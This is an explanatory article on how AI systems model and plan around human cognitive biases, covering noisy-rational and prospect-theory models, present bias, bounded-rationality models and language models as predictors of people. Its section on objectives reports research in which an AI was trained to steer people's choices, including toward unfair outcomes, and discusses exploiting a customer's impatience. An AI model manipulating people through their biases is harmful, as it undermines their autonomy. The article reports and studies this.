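# AI systems that plan around human cognitive biases

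## What planning around human biases means

An AI system that works alongside people has to anticipate what they will do. A self-driving car has to predict whether the oncoming driver will brake, and a system that gives medical advice needs some idea of which advice the patient will ignore. The part of the system that makes these predictions is its human model. Most human models assume people choose whatever serves them best, apart from random mistakes. But many human mistakes recur in the same form, which makes them predictable. Planning around human biases means including those predictable mistakes in the human model and choosing the system's actions accordingly.

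*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person choosing between $100 for certain and a gamble that pays $130 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $104 on average (0.8 × 130), yet most people take the $100. A system that assumes people choose optimally predicts the gamble and is wrong more often than right. Having the system allow for random mistakes helps less than one might expect.

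### Goals, planners and the noisy-rational formula

A reward function, R, assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; it describes what the person does but not why. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy. Two people can share a reward function (more dollars are better) and still behave differently because their planners differ. For example, one weighs each payoff by its probability, while the other tends to avoid any chance of leaving with nothing. The human model is the AI system's approximation of the person's policy. Some human models derive the policy from a reward function and a planner, while others learn it directly from records of behaviour.

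The most widely used planner is the noisy-rational one, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(θR(a))

Here R(a) is the expected reward of action a, and θ ≥ 0 is the rationality coefficient. Dividing each exponential by the sum over all available actions gives the probabilities. At θ = 0 the person picks at random, and as θ grows they get closer to always picking the best action. Many papers write β or α instead of θ. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) traces the formula to Luce's 1959 work on choice and to a 2010 machine learning paper by Ziebart and colleagues. More recently, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to people who are still finding out what they like, but cautions that the formula captures only a failure to optimise and does not describe learning.

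Applied to the two options above, the formula gives

P(take the $100) = 1 / (1 + exp(4θ))

where the 4 is the four dollars by which the gamble is better on average. With θ = 0.1 the probability is about 40%, and with θ = 1 it is below 2%. No permitted value of θ lifts it above one half. Suppose that three people in four take the sure money. The closest the formula can come is θ = 0, a prediction of fifty-fifty, which amounts to concluding that people choose by coin toss. That is a poor description of a group in which three quarters do the same thing. Kwon and colleagues put the fault in the formula's structure: it rescales rewards but leaves probabilities as they are, so it has no means of representing someone who treats an 80% chance as less than it is. Their own model, which draws on prospect theory, distorts both.

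All of this measures reward in dollars, but the person may value money differently. If each extra dollar matters slightly less to them, so that x dollars are worth x^0.8, the sure $100 is worth 39.8 and the gamble is worth 39.3 on average, so they are right to take the $100. Whether a choice is biased therefore depends on what the person wants. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic deviation from rationality. For a system that is supposed to help, a more useful definition is a systematic, predictable departure from the choice that best serves the person's own goals. The drawback of this definition is that a system that is wrong about the person's goals will also be wrong about their biases.

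### Noise and bias

A random slip and a bias can look identical on a single occasion, but they can be told apart when the situation repeats. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Anyone who had watched would expect route A on day five. The noisy-rational model, with the goal fixed as getting to the office, still predicts route B with high confidence, because in this model the probability of an action in a given situation does not depend on anything the person did before.

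For prediction, the correlation between errors matters much more than whether they come from habit, limited thinking time or a named bias. The errors are correlated across one person's days in the walking example and across people in the $100 example. Laidlaw and Dragan account for this by applying the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action, so each day's walk becomes evidence about which policy the person has.

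Correlated errors do more damage than independent ones when the aim is to learn what people want. Suppose a thousand people compare two answers, and each has a 30% chance of picking the worse one by accident. The majority will almost certainly favour the better answer, and asking more people makes this even more likely. But if a shared bias leads 70% of people to the worse answer, a larger sample only increases the chance that the majority is wrong.

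This is a current problem for language models, because developers train many of them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns scores that fit the comparisons, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs with high scores. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models normally learn these scores using the noisy-rational formula with one fixed coefficient, which treats every human error as uniform noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that training tolerates a good deal of random mislabelling, but that a reward model is likely to learn errors that consistently lean in one direction, and that a larger dataset does not reliably fix this.

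Horter and colleagues' fix is to have a language model estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect a bias, and to lower the coefficient for the suspect ones. On two datasets built to elicit biases, the models they trained this way preferred the biased answer less often. But the method still treats bias as heavy noise. Because the coefficient never drops below zero, a suspect comparison can count for very little, but it can't count as evidence for the answer the rater rejected.

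To use a person's errors as evidence of what they want, a system needs to model the direction of those errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that perfectly predicts the next cigarette may still get this person's values wrong. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot that knew how a person was irrational sometimes learned the reward function better than it could have from a perfectly rational person. One reason is that a rational person can behave the same way under several reward functions, while a short-sighted person would act differently under each. The result depends on the robot having the correct model of the irrationality, which is hard to get in practice.

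### From observation to action

A system that plans around biases runs through a loop:

1. Observe what the person does, and in what circumstances.
2. Infer the person's goals and biases from those observations.
3. Predict how the person would respond to each action the system could take.
4. Choose the action that scores best by some objective.

The last two steps fit in one line. If a_R is an action of the system and a_H a response of the person, the system picks the a_R that maximises

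Σ P(a_H | a_R) · U(a_R, a_H)

with the sum running over the person's possible responses. P is the human model, and U is whatever the designers have told the system to value.

Kwon and colleagues illustrate the loop with a self-driving car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic as a human driver approaches a yellow light. If the driver speeds up, there is a 95% chance of making it through and saving a little time, but failure could mean a ticket or a crash. Braking is the rational choice in this example, so a car with a noisy-rational model predicts that the driver will brake, and it turns. A car whose model allows for risk-seeking drivers predicts that this one will run the light, and it waits. The two cars have the same sensors and the same goal of avoiding a collision, and differ only in their assumption about how people choose.

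The human model doesn't have to be written as a formula. A large language model contains one implicitly, since it can forecast, when asked, what a person will do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested such forecasts on 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would pick, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. A leading model of 2024 therefore made roughly the same mistake as assuming that people choose optimally.

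Later work suggests that the picture depends on the kind of decision. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a base model and the same model after the training that turns it into an assistant. In games of several rounds, such as bargaining and persuasion, the base model predicted human moves better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. On one-shot games and simple lotteries the assistant version won more often, by about two to one in the case of lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training pulls a model towards how people ought to behave, which does little harm where people more or less do behave that way and a lot where they retaliate or hold grudges. (A count of wins shows which model came closer to the human data, and leaves open whether either came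 close.)

Two formal frameworks recur in work on the loop. One is the assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets one in the video game Minecraft. The person has a particular house in mind, the assistant cannot see the plan, and both gain a point for every correct block and lose one for every wrong block. The assistant does well only by working out the plan from what the person does, so it needs a human model to connect actions with intentions. If the person misplaces blocks in some regular way and the human model leaves that out, the assistant will mistake the errors for part of the design. Fern and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The framework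 is attractive because the assistant's success depends on the person's real goal rather than the person's approval, which removes a reason to deceive.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a planning problem in which part of the world's state is hidden. The planning system assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, and uses them to choose actions. Once the person's policy is fixed, an assistance game becomes a POMDP in which the person's goal is hidden, and a designer can treat the person's biases or false beliefs as hidden too. For example, the system might consider two hypotheses about someone facing the $100 choice. The person is either a noisy maximiser, who takes the sure money 40% of the time, or a risk-averse chooser, who takes it 75% of the time. If the two start out equally likely, one safe choice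 raises the probability that the person is risk-averse to 65%, and three in a row raise it to 87%. A good plan also takes into account the information an action would bring, so the system may ask a question or offer a small test before it commits itself. Exact solutions take too much computation for all but small problems, and the Minecraft game has more than 10^400 possible goals.

### Where the question came from

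In the 1950s, Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that human choices fall short of the ideal because people choose only as well as limited time, memory, attention and knowledge allow. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) recounts Simon's view that people "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that reaches some level of aspiration and stop looking for a better one. This explains why people make errors but does little to predict the direction of those errors.

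In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the directions in which people's choices are biased. In their account, people are cautious about fairly likely gains and take risks for improbable ones, and the pattern reverses for losses. An 80% chance of $130 is a fairly likely gain, so their account predicts that people will prefer the sure $100. They also studied judgement. In one well-known problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most rate it more likely that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be right because the first group is part of the second. Gulati and colleagues write that researchers have since identified about 200 biases, and that no theory of where they come from is widely accepted. A designer therefore cannot derive a person's biases from first principles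 and has to choose which ones to model.

Computer scientists came to human biases through inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell put forward in 2000. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and the usual versions assumed that the behaviour was optimal up to random noise. This was a problem for researchers in AI alignment, who want AI systems to act on human goals, because a system that mistakes human errors for human wishes will pursue the errors. Owain Evans and colleagues responded with an algorithm that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. In an interview, *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house and goes to a party instead. That might be weakness of will or a sincere belief in living for the moment, and Evans asks of an AI that only watches, "how would it decide what are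 biases and values?" He thought the work had mostly made clear how difficult the problem is.

### One prediction, different objectives

The system's objective, U, enters only at the end of the loop, and observing, inferring and predicting don't determine what it should be. The same human model can be used with any U. Gulati and colleagues note that casinos, advertisers and the makers of addictive apps have long used knowledge of biases, and they argue for using it in collaboration instead.

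Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that an AI system designed to influence people's choices can be given either a fair or an unfair goal. They first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people in a simple game, where each turn is a choice between two squares that may or may not pay a reward. They then used that imitation to train a second AI system to schedule the rewards so that players would favour one square. The system had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could only vary the timing. New human players still chose the target square 70% of the time. In another game, which involved exchanges between two parties, the researchers trained one system to seek an unfair outcome and another of the same design to seek a fair one. In the research agency CSIRO's announcement of the study, *AIs influence on human decision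 making* (2021), Dezfouli adds that the same knowledge can help people detect and avoid such patterns.

A benevolent objective does not remove the difficulty. A system might time its messages to exploit a customer's impatience so that the customer saves for retirement, which the customer wants to do. This serves the customer's own goals but works through a weakness in their decision-making, and there is no agreement on whether that counts as manipulation.

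## How human biases are written into a model an AI can use

To predict biased choices, a model of a person needs a planner that makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. A designer can build one by altering part of a perfect planner's calculation, by limiting the time or knowledge that goes into the calculation so that errors result, or by training a neural network on records of what people chose.

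### Altering the Bellman update

A perfect planner's calculation is the Bellman update. A state, s, is the situation a person is in, and its value, V(s), is the total reward they can expect from there onwards. The update computes the value of each state from the values of the states that could come next:

V(s) ← max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of each possible next state s′, then averages these sums, weighted by the probabilities P. The value of s is the highest of these averages. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Repeating this update until the values settle gives the optimal plan.

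In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan alter one part of this update at a time to produce different biases. Suppose a driver can take either a back road or a motorway. The motorway is 10 minutes faster than the back road when it is clear, which is 80% of the time, and 30 minutes slower when it is jammed. On average it saves 2 minutes (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), so a driver who wants to minimise average travel time takes it.

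The noisy-rational model replaces the maximum with an average that weights each action by exp(θ × its value). With θ = 0.5, the driver takes the motorway 73% of the time. Because the update uses this average, the planner also accounts for its own future mistakes and places a lower value on states where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Changing the transition probabilities, P, models a driver who misjudges the odds. For the illusion of control, Chan and colleagues raise every probability to a power n and rescale so that they sum to one. With n = 2, the driver treats the 80% chance of a clear road as 94%. With n = 0.5, the driver treats it as 67%, and the back road looks better. For optimism and pessimism, they multiply each probability by exp(ω × that outcome's value) before rescaling. A pessimist with ω = −0.05 treats the 20% chance of a jam as 65%. If every gain and loss doubled,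 the pessimist would misjudge the odds even more, while the driver with the illusion of control would misjudge them by the same amount as before.

A model can represent loss aversion by changing the reward. A gain of r counts as log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size as −c · log(1 + r), where c sets how much worse losses feel. Suppose a driver is choosing between a back road and a motorway that will probably save 10 minutes but could cause a 30-minute delay. At c = 1 the driver prefers the motorway, but at c = 3 the possible delay outweighs the likely saving and the driver takes the back road. A model can also replace the sum of present and future reward with something closer to their maximum, which represents people who judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted.

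The remaining changes concern time. The lower γ is, the more short-sighted the planner becomes, while stopping after h rounds of the update makes it ignore everything more than h steps away. In hyperbolic discounting, value drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. To model this, Chan and colleagues use an update from Alexander and Brown that replaces the bracket with (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)). For a single reward of size r that is D steps away, repeating this update gives a value of r / (1 + krD). With r = 10 and k = 0.1, the values at delays of zero, one, two and three steps are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5.

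The curve has the right shape, but this planner's preference between two rewards never reverses as they get closer. The formula can be rearranged as 1/V = 1/r + kD, so postponing two rewards by the same number of steps adds the same amount to 1/V for each and doesn't change their order. But a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days and then, a month later, take the $100 immediately. To capture this reversal, a model has to distinguish what a person plans to do from what they will do when the time comes.

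### Naive and sophisticated present bias

A simple way to write present bias is to count today's costs and rewards in full and multiply all later ones by a constant, b, below one. This can make a person change their mind, because a cost or reward that was discounted in advance counts in full once its day arrives. What the person does also depends on whether they expect these changes. A naive person assumes they will stick to today's plan, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts that they won't.

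Suppose someone has to fill in a form by Wednesday, and the effort is 10 on Monday, 13 on Tuesday and 18 on Wednesday. Without present bias, they would do it on Monday. With b = 0.7, a naive person on Monday counts Tuesday's effort as only 9.1 (0.7 × 13), so they put the form off, planning to do it on Tuesday. On Tuesday they compare 13 now with 12.6 (0.7 × 18) for Wednesday, so they put it off again and end up doing it on Wednesday, when it takes the most effort. A sophisticated person foresees on Monday that they would put it off again on Tuesday. They therefore compare 10 now with 12.6 for Wednesday, and fill in the form on Monday.

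Sophistication does not always help. Suppose the same numbers are rewards and the person can take only one. The best plan is to wait until Wednesday for the 18. The naive person plans to do this, because Wednesday's reward counts as 12.6 against 10 now, but gives in on Tuesday and takes the 13. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on Tuesday, and since Tuesday's 13 counts as only 9.1 now, they take the 10.

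In both examples the two people have the same goal and the same b. To model the sophisticated person, a system works backwards from the last day, working out what each later self will do. To model the naive person, it needs two policies, the one the person expects to follow and the one they will actually follow. The inference algorithm by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman allows for both kinds of person. The distinction also affects what help a person would accept, since only someone who expects to give in has a reason to want an early deadline.

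### Prospect theory and the $100 choice

Chan and colleagues worked in simulation, partly because nobody can assign a bias to a volunteer. Their n, ω, c and k are therefore settings to vary and do not come from measurements of people. Prospect theory does come with measured values. The version that Kwon and colleagues put into a robot is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory a gain of R has the subjective value

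v(R) = R^α

and a loss of the same size has the value −λR^β. With α and β below one, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. With λ above one, losses weigh more than gains. For gains, the weight that replaces a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is now a measure of distortion and has nothing to do with discounting. Losses have a function of the same form with its own parameter, δ. When γ is below one, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

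The theory is "cumulative" because it ranks the outcomes before weighting them. The weight of the best gain is w applied to its probability. The weight of each one after that is w applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus the total weight already assigned. In the gamble that pays $130 with probability 0.8, the $130 gets weight w(0.8) and the $0 gets w(1) − w(0.8).

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains were α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. With these values, the sure $100 is worth 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and winning $130 is worth 130^0.88, or about 72.5. The 0.8 chance of winning gets a weight of 0.607, so the gamble is worth 0.607 × 72.5, or about 44.0. This is less than 57.5, so the model predicts that people take the sure money.

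Nearly all of this comes from probability weighting. If the gamble kept its true probability of 0.8, it would score 58.0 and narrowly beat the sure $100. If dollars counted at face value and only the probability changed, the gamble would be worth $79, well below the sure $100. A human model with a curved value function but no probability weighting would therefore wrongly predict that the person takes the gamble, at least with these parameters.

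Kwon and colleagues convert the scores into choice probabilities with the same exponential formula that the noisy-rational model uses. The safe option scores 13.5 higher, so with θ = 0.08 their model predicts that three in four people will take the $100, a share that the noisy-rational model could not reach.

The same functions produce the reversal for losses. Suppose someone must choose between losing $100 for certain and an 80% chance of losing $130. With the 1992 estimates for losses (β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, δ = 0.69), the sure loss scores about −129 and the gamble about −109, so the model predicts that people will gamble. The model also gives a 5% chance of a gain a weight of about 13%, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets.

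Prospect theory leaves the modeller to decide which outcome counts as zero, neither a gain nor a loss. A driver may treat arriving at 9:05 as a loss if they expected to arrive at nine, or as a gain if they expected a traffic jam. The theory's parameters can also be hard to tell apart. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) fitted it to the choices of people and language models. They found that when every outcome is a loss, the data cannot separate loss aversion (λ) from decisiveness (θ), because doubling either has the same effect.

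### Errors that follow from limits

Prospect theory describes which way people err and takes no account of how hard the problem is. Another family of models starts from the difficulty. Resource-rational analysis treats thinking as something that costs time and effort, and assumes that people use the way of thinking that gives the best return:

maximise over h: E[reward of the action that h leads to] − cost(h)

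where h is a mental strategy, such as "compare the first five phone tariffs and take the cheapest". Someone who stops after five of forty tariffs may miss the best one and still be right to stop, if reading the other thirty-five would cost more than it is likely to save. The approach makes Simon's idea of bounded rationality more precise, since it predicts when people will stop looking. Its weak point is the cost term. Nobody observes the cost of a thought directly, and a modeller who is free to choose the costs can make almost any behaviour look sensible.

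*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates how long people think instead of assuming they think for the right length of time. In one example, a person prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes for orange when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star is harder to find but no longer than before, the same person goes for blue. The noisy-rational model cannot explain the switch, because its probabilities depend on how good each option is, not on how hard that is to work out.

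One method uses a planning algorithm that can stop at any point and still give an answer. The system records what the algorithm would do after each step of planning and compares these answers with what the person did. It then estimates the person's goals together with a probability distribution over their planning budget, the number of planning steps they take. Trying every budget takes little more computation than trying the largest, since a twenty-step search also produces the answers for all the shorter ones.

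In a maze with simulated travellers, the method predicted the next move 44% of the time, against 20% for a noisy-rational model. These were ideal conditions, because Jacob and colleagues generated the travellers from their own model. The gains were much smaller with real people. The method predicted 44.2% of human chess moves, against 43.8% for an existing method that also uses search. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the method and the noisy-rational model performed almost equally well, and the noisy-rational model did slightly better when the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty (83.5% against 82.7%).

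The estimated budgets were more informative than the accuracy figures. They rose with the strength of the chess player, the strength of the opponent and the time allowed per move. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to use words literally, while stronger players sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob suggests that an assistant could use such a model to step in when a person is about to make a mistake.

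Limited planning can also cause mistakes that noise does not describe. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people who lock themselves out because they didn't plan far enough ahead to take their keys. The paper's model includes three kinds of error. The person may briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks stacks "paer". They may plan only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. Or they may slip while carrying out a good plan.

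Researchers tested the model on short animations. In one, a character wants a red gem behind two locked doors, uses the only key within reach on the first door, and gets stuck at the second. Human viewers named the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, and so did the model. A noisy-rational model's guess shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach, because a planner that had thought everything through would not have wasted the key. Over 16 such animations, the model's guesses correlated at 0.87 with the average guesses of 18 viewers. Simpler models did slightly better on animations that contained only slips of execution. These results concern how people interpret mistakes and do not establish how often people make each kind, because the researchers designed the animations.

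False beliefs need another approach. Someone who thinks the pharmacy closes at eight, when it closes at six, can plan perfectly and still arrive too late. A system models this person by running the ordinary Bellman update on the world as they believe it to be. The driver with the illusion of control also has the wrong probabilities, but theirs are wrong everywhere and follow one rule, whereas a false belief concerns a particular fact and may disappear when somebody corrects it. Keeping track of what the person believes is difficult because even ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations of belief.

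### Models trained on human choices

A designer who doesn't know which of these mechanisms is at work can train a model on people's choices. The standard dataset for risky choice, choices13k, covers about 13,000 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 90% of these data to read each problem as text and predict what share of people would pick each option. On the remaining data, the three training methods they tried gave typical errors (root mean squared error) of about 12 percentage points. Of two earlier models they cite, a version of prospect theory with neural networks inside it had an error of about 14 points. The other, a specialised network with some economic theory built in, blends several value and probability-weighting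 functions and did slightly better than the language model, with an error of about 11 points.

One of the three methods was reinforcement learning, in which the language model wrote out its reasoning before each prediction and earned more reward the closer the prediction came to the real share. After training, the reasoning referred more often to psychological factors and biases. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with choices from a simulated agent that maximised expected value, the reasoning changed to match. They hope that such reasoning can explain human behaviour, although reasoning that accompanies a good prediction may not correctly describe why people chose as they did.

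*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, the most ambitious model of this type. Researchers made it by fine-tuning a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. Each experiment is written out as a transcript, and the training counts only the model's errors on the words that record a participant's response. Centaur predicted the responses of participants it had not seen in training better than existing cognitive models did.

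Critics accept much of Centaur's predictive success but dispute what it means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism of thought, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about the two-step task. In this task, a first choice leads, with some randomness, to a second choice that may bring a reward. A good player works out which first choice tends to lead to the better second one, while many people repeat whatever was last followed by a reward. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of the two strategies, but has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by its consequences.

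This objection matters less for a system that only has to forecast the next choice than it does for psychology, but it matters more when the system also has to influence that choice. Showing a driver the true odds of a jam should help if they avoid the motorway because they overestimate that risk, but it will make no difference if they avoid it because they hate delays. A model that predicts "back road" in both cases without representing the cause gives the system no basis for choosing between interventions.

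### Language models as models of people

A general-purpose language model is the easiest human model to obtain because it needs no special training to make forecasts about people. In the 2024 tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's step-by-step forecasts were too rational, and their correlation with what people chose was only 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, its forecasts were no longer especially rational, but they predicted people's choices no better (0.48), and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what the human participants had chosen.

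Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer a person's preferences from a choice, and GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences. People, too, tend to assume that others act rationally, and a model may learn that assumption from human writing. This would also explain why the forecasts look plausible to human readers.

It is hard to say whether newer models still overestimate how rational people are, because most recent studies test the models' own choices. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models, including GPT-5.1, with 360 people on gambles where people tend to depart from maximising expected value. The choices of leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with maximising the expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. Conversational models were less rational than reasoning models, but their choices were not much closer to people's. The highest correlation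 between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42, and the conversational models reacted more strongly than people did to whether a gamble was described in terms of gains or losses. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models with reasoning switched on maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise.

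More direct evidence comes from the Keynesian beauty contest, a guessing game in which players typically pick a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average. To play well, a player has to estimate accurately how far ahead the others think. According to TechWorld BD's *AI models overestimate human rationality in strategic games* (2025), ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 overestimated how strategically most people reason. ARY News' *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds* adds that the models adjusted their guesses to the opponents described to them, from first-year students to game theorists, but not by enough.

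*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how well models predict human responses. It assembled transcripts from 208,021 participants and measured how much probability open models gave to each response. As in the multi-round games that Shapira and colleagues studied, base models did better than the models developers made from them, in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, but they have been growing. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models improved. The differences were largest on reasoning and language tasks.

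Other results are more favourable to language models. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people make decisions in conversation with a chatbot, some of them after a mentally tiring dialogue. The scenarios came from a well-known study of status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the existing option. Simulated participants based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced the bias at the group level. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as people's forecasts. A model can evidently be useful for predicting how a change of wording will move an average and still be poor at predicting one person's choice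 between gambles.

Getting the direction of an effect right may not be enough to predict people's other choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard and a premium product. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, rather than a routine replacement, made every model more likely to choose the premium version, as it does with people. Under the theory that Sun and colleagues use, people respond this way because the description makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue that they could analyse in this way showed both changes. A system that used such a model to simulate shoppers could correctly predict that a cue increases sales of the premium product but be wrong about what happens when the price goes up.

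The tendency that Liu and colleagues found therefore persists, at least where models reason step by step about money and odds. But none of these studies repeats that team's forecasting test on a leading 2026 model, and a model that maximises expected value in its own choices might still correctly predict that people won't do the same.

### Choosing between the families

The families differ in how much data they need. Prospect theory has a handful of parameters, with published values to start from, and Kwon and colleagues fitted their driving model to the answers of 30 people. In the simulations of Chan and colleagues, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong setting still did better than a noisy-rational one. Planning-budget models need an algorithm that can solve the task, which exists for chess and mazes but not for choosing a career. They may also need a lot of behavioural data.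 Jacob and colleagues used about 6 million chess moves to learn how good positions are, before estimating any player's budget. Centaur needed 10 million choices. A general language model needs no new data to produce a forecast, but the designer needs some to check the forecast's accuracy.

A system that works with one person also has to adapt to that person. If it models the person with a formula, it can adjust λ or b after observing a few choices, and an engineer can see what has changed. With a language model, the usual method is to describe the person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tried this with age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, and it made almost no difference to predictions about individuals. One possible reason is that the transcript of a participant's earlier answers already contains more information about them than a description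 would.

New situations are a problem for every family of model. Among the learned models, Centaur has the best evidence that it can handle them. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted responses better than the model it came from on tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Anyone can apply a formula to a new gamble, but its measured parameters may not carry over. Most estimates come from choices with written odds, and people choose differently when they have learned the odds from experience. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes, their human participants moved closer to maximising the expected payoff. A commuter who has driven the same motorway for a year has learned the odds of a jam from experience, so a human model fitted to questionnaire answers could easily overstate the commuter's bias.

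## Predicting a biased person and acting around them

The least intrusive way for an AI system to use a model of human behaviour is to take the person's behaviour as given, biases included, and adapt only its own. For example, if drivers tend to brake too early at yellow lights, a self-driving car behind them can keep a longer gap.

### From a prediction to a plan

For a single decision, it is enough to pick the action with the best average result over the person's likely responses. Longer tasks are harder because the person acts repeatedly and each action changes the situation. Let T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H) be the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the system takes action a_R and the person takes action a_H. With a human model P(a_H | s), the designer can average over the person's actions:

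T′(s′ | s, a_R) = Σ P(a_H | s) · T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H)

The system can now treat the person as part of the environment, and any standard planning or reinforcement learning method can search for its best policy. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents for a cooking game this way in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. This shortcut assumes that people keep behaving as P predicts whatever the system does, so it doesn't account for people who learn.

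A more accurate prediction improves the plan only if it changes which action the system chooses. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left. Turning now is worth 1 if the oncoming driver stops and −99 if the driver comes through, while waiting is worth 0. The car should turn only if the driver is more than 99% likely to stop, so it waits whether the predicted probability is 60% or 90%. But if the two possible mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and changing the prediction from 40% to 60% would reverse the decision.

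### The yellow light and the falling tower

Kwon and colleagues tested whether a robot benefits from a human model based on prospect theory. They first surveyed 30 people, who imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%. Some questions included the odds, some included a record of earlier cars (the light had turned red for 19 out of 380), and some included no information about the odds. Participants answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

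Most participants stopped in every version. Kwon and colleagues report that between 55% and 80% stopped in the versions that gave some information about the odds. Stopping was the better choice when the light was 95% likely to turn red and the worse one when it was 5% likely. The participants were therefore too cautious, unlike the driver in the researchers' example, who speeds up to make the light.

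When the chance of a red light was 95%, the noisy-rational and risk-aware models fitted participants' answers equally well. When it was 5%, the risk-aware model fitted much better, because it could represent drivers who overestimate both the chance of a red light and how bad it would be to run it. When one option was far better than the other, participants chose it 93% of the time, so modeling their biases could improve predictions only a little.

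The second task was to build a tower of cups together with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In an online study, 50 people watched videos of both kinds of tower, and 84% chose the stable one. The noisy-rational model could not predict this majority because it gives a higher probability to the option with the higher average score, which was the unstable tower.

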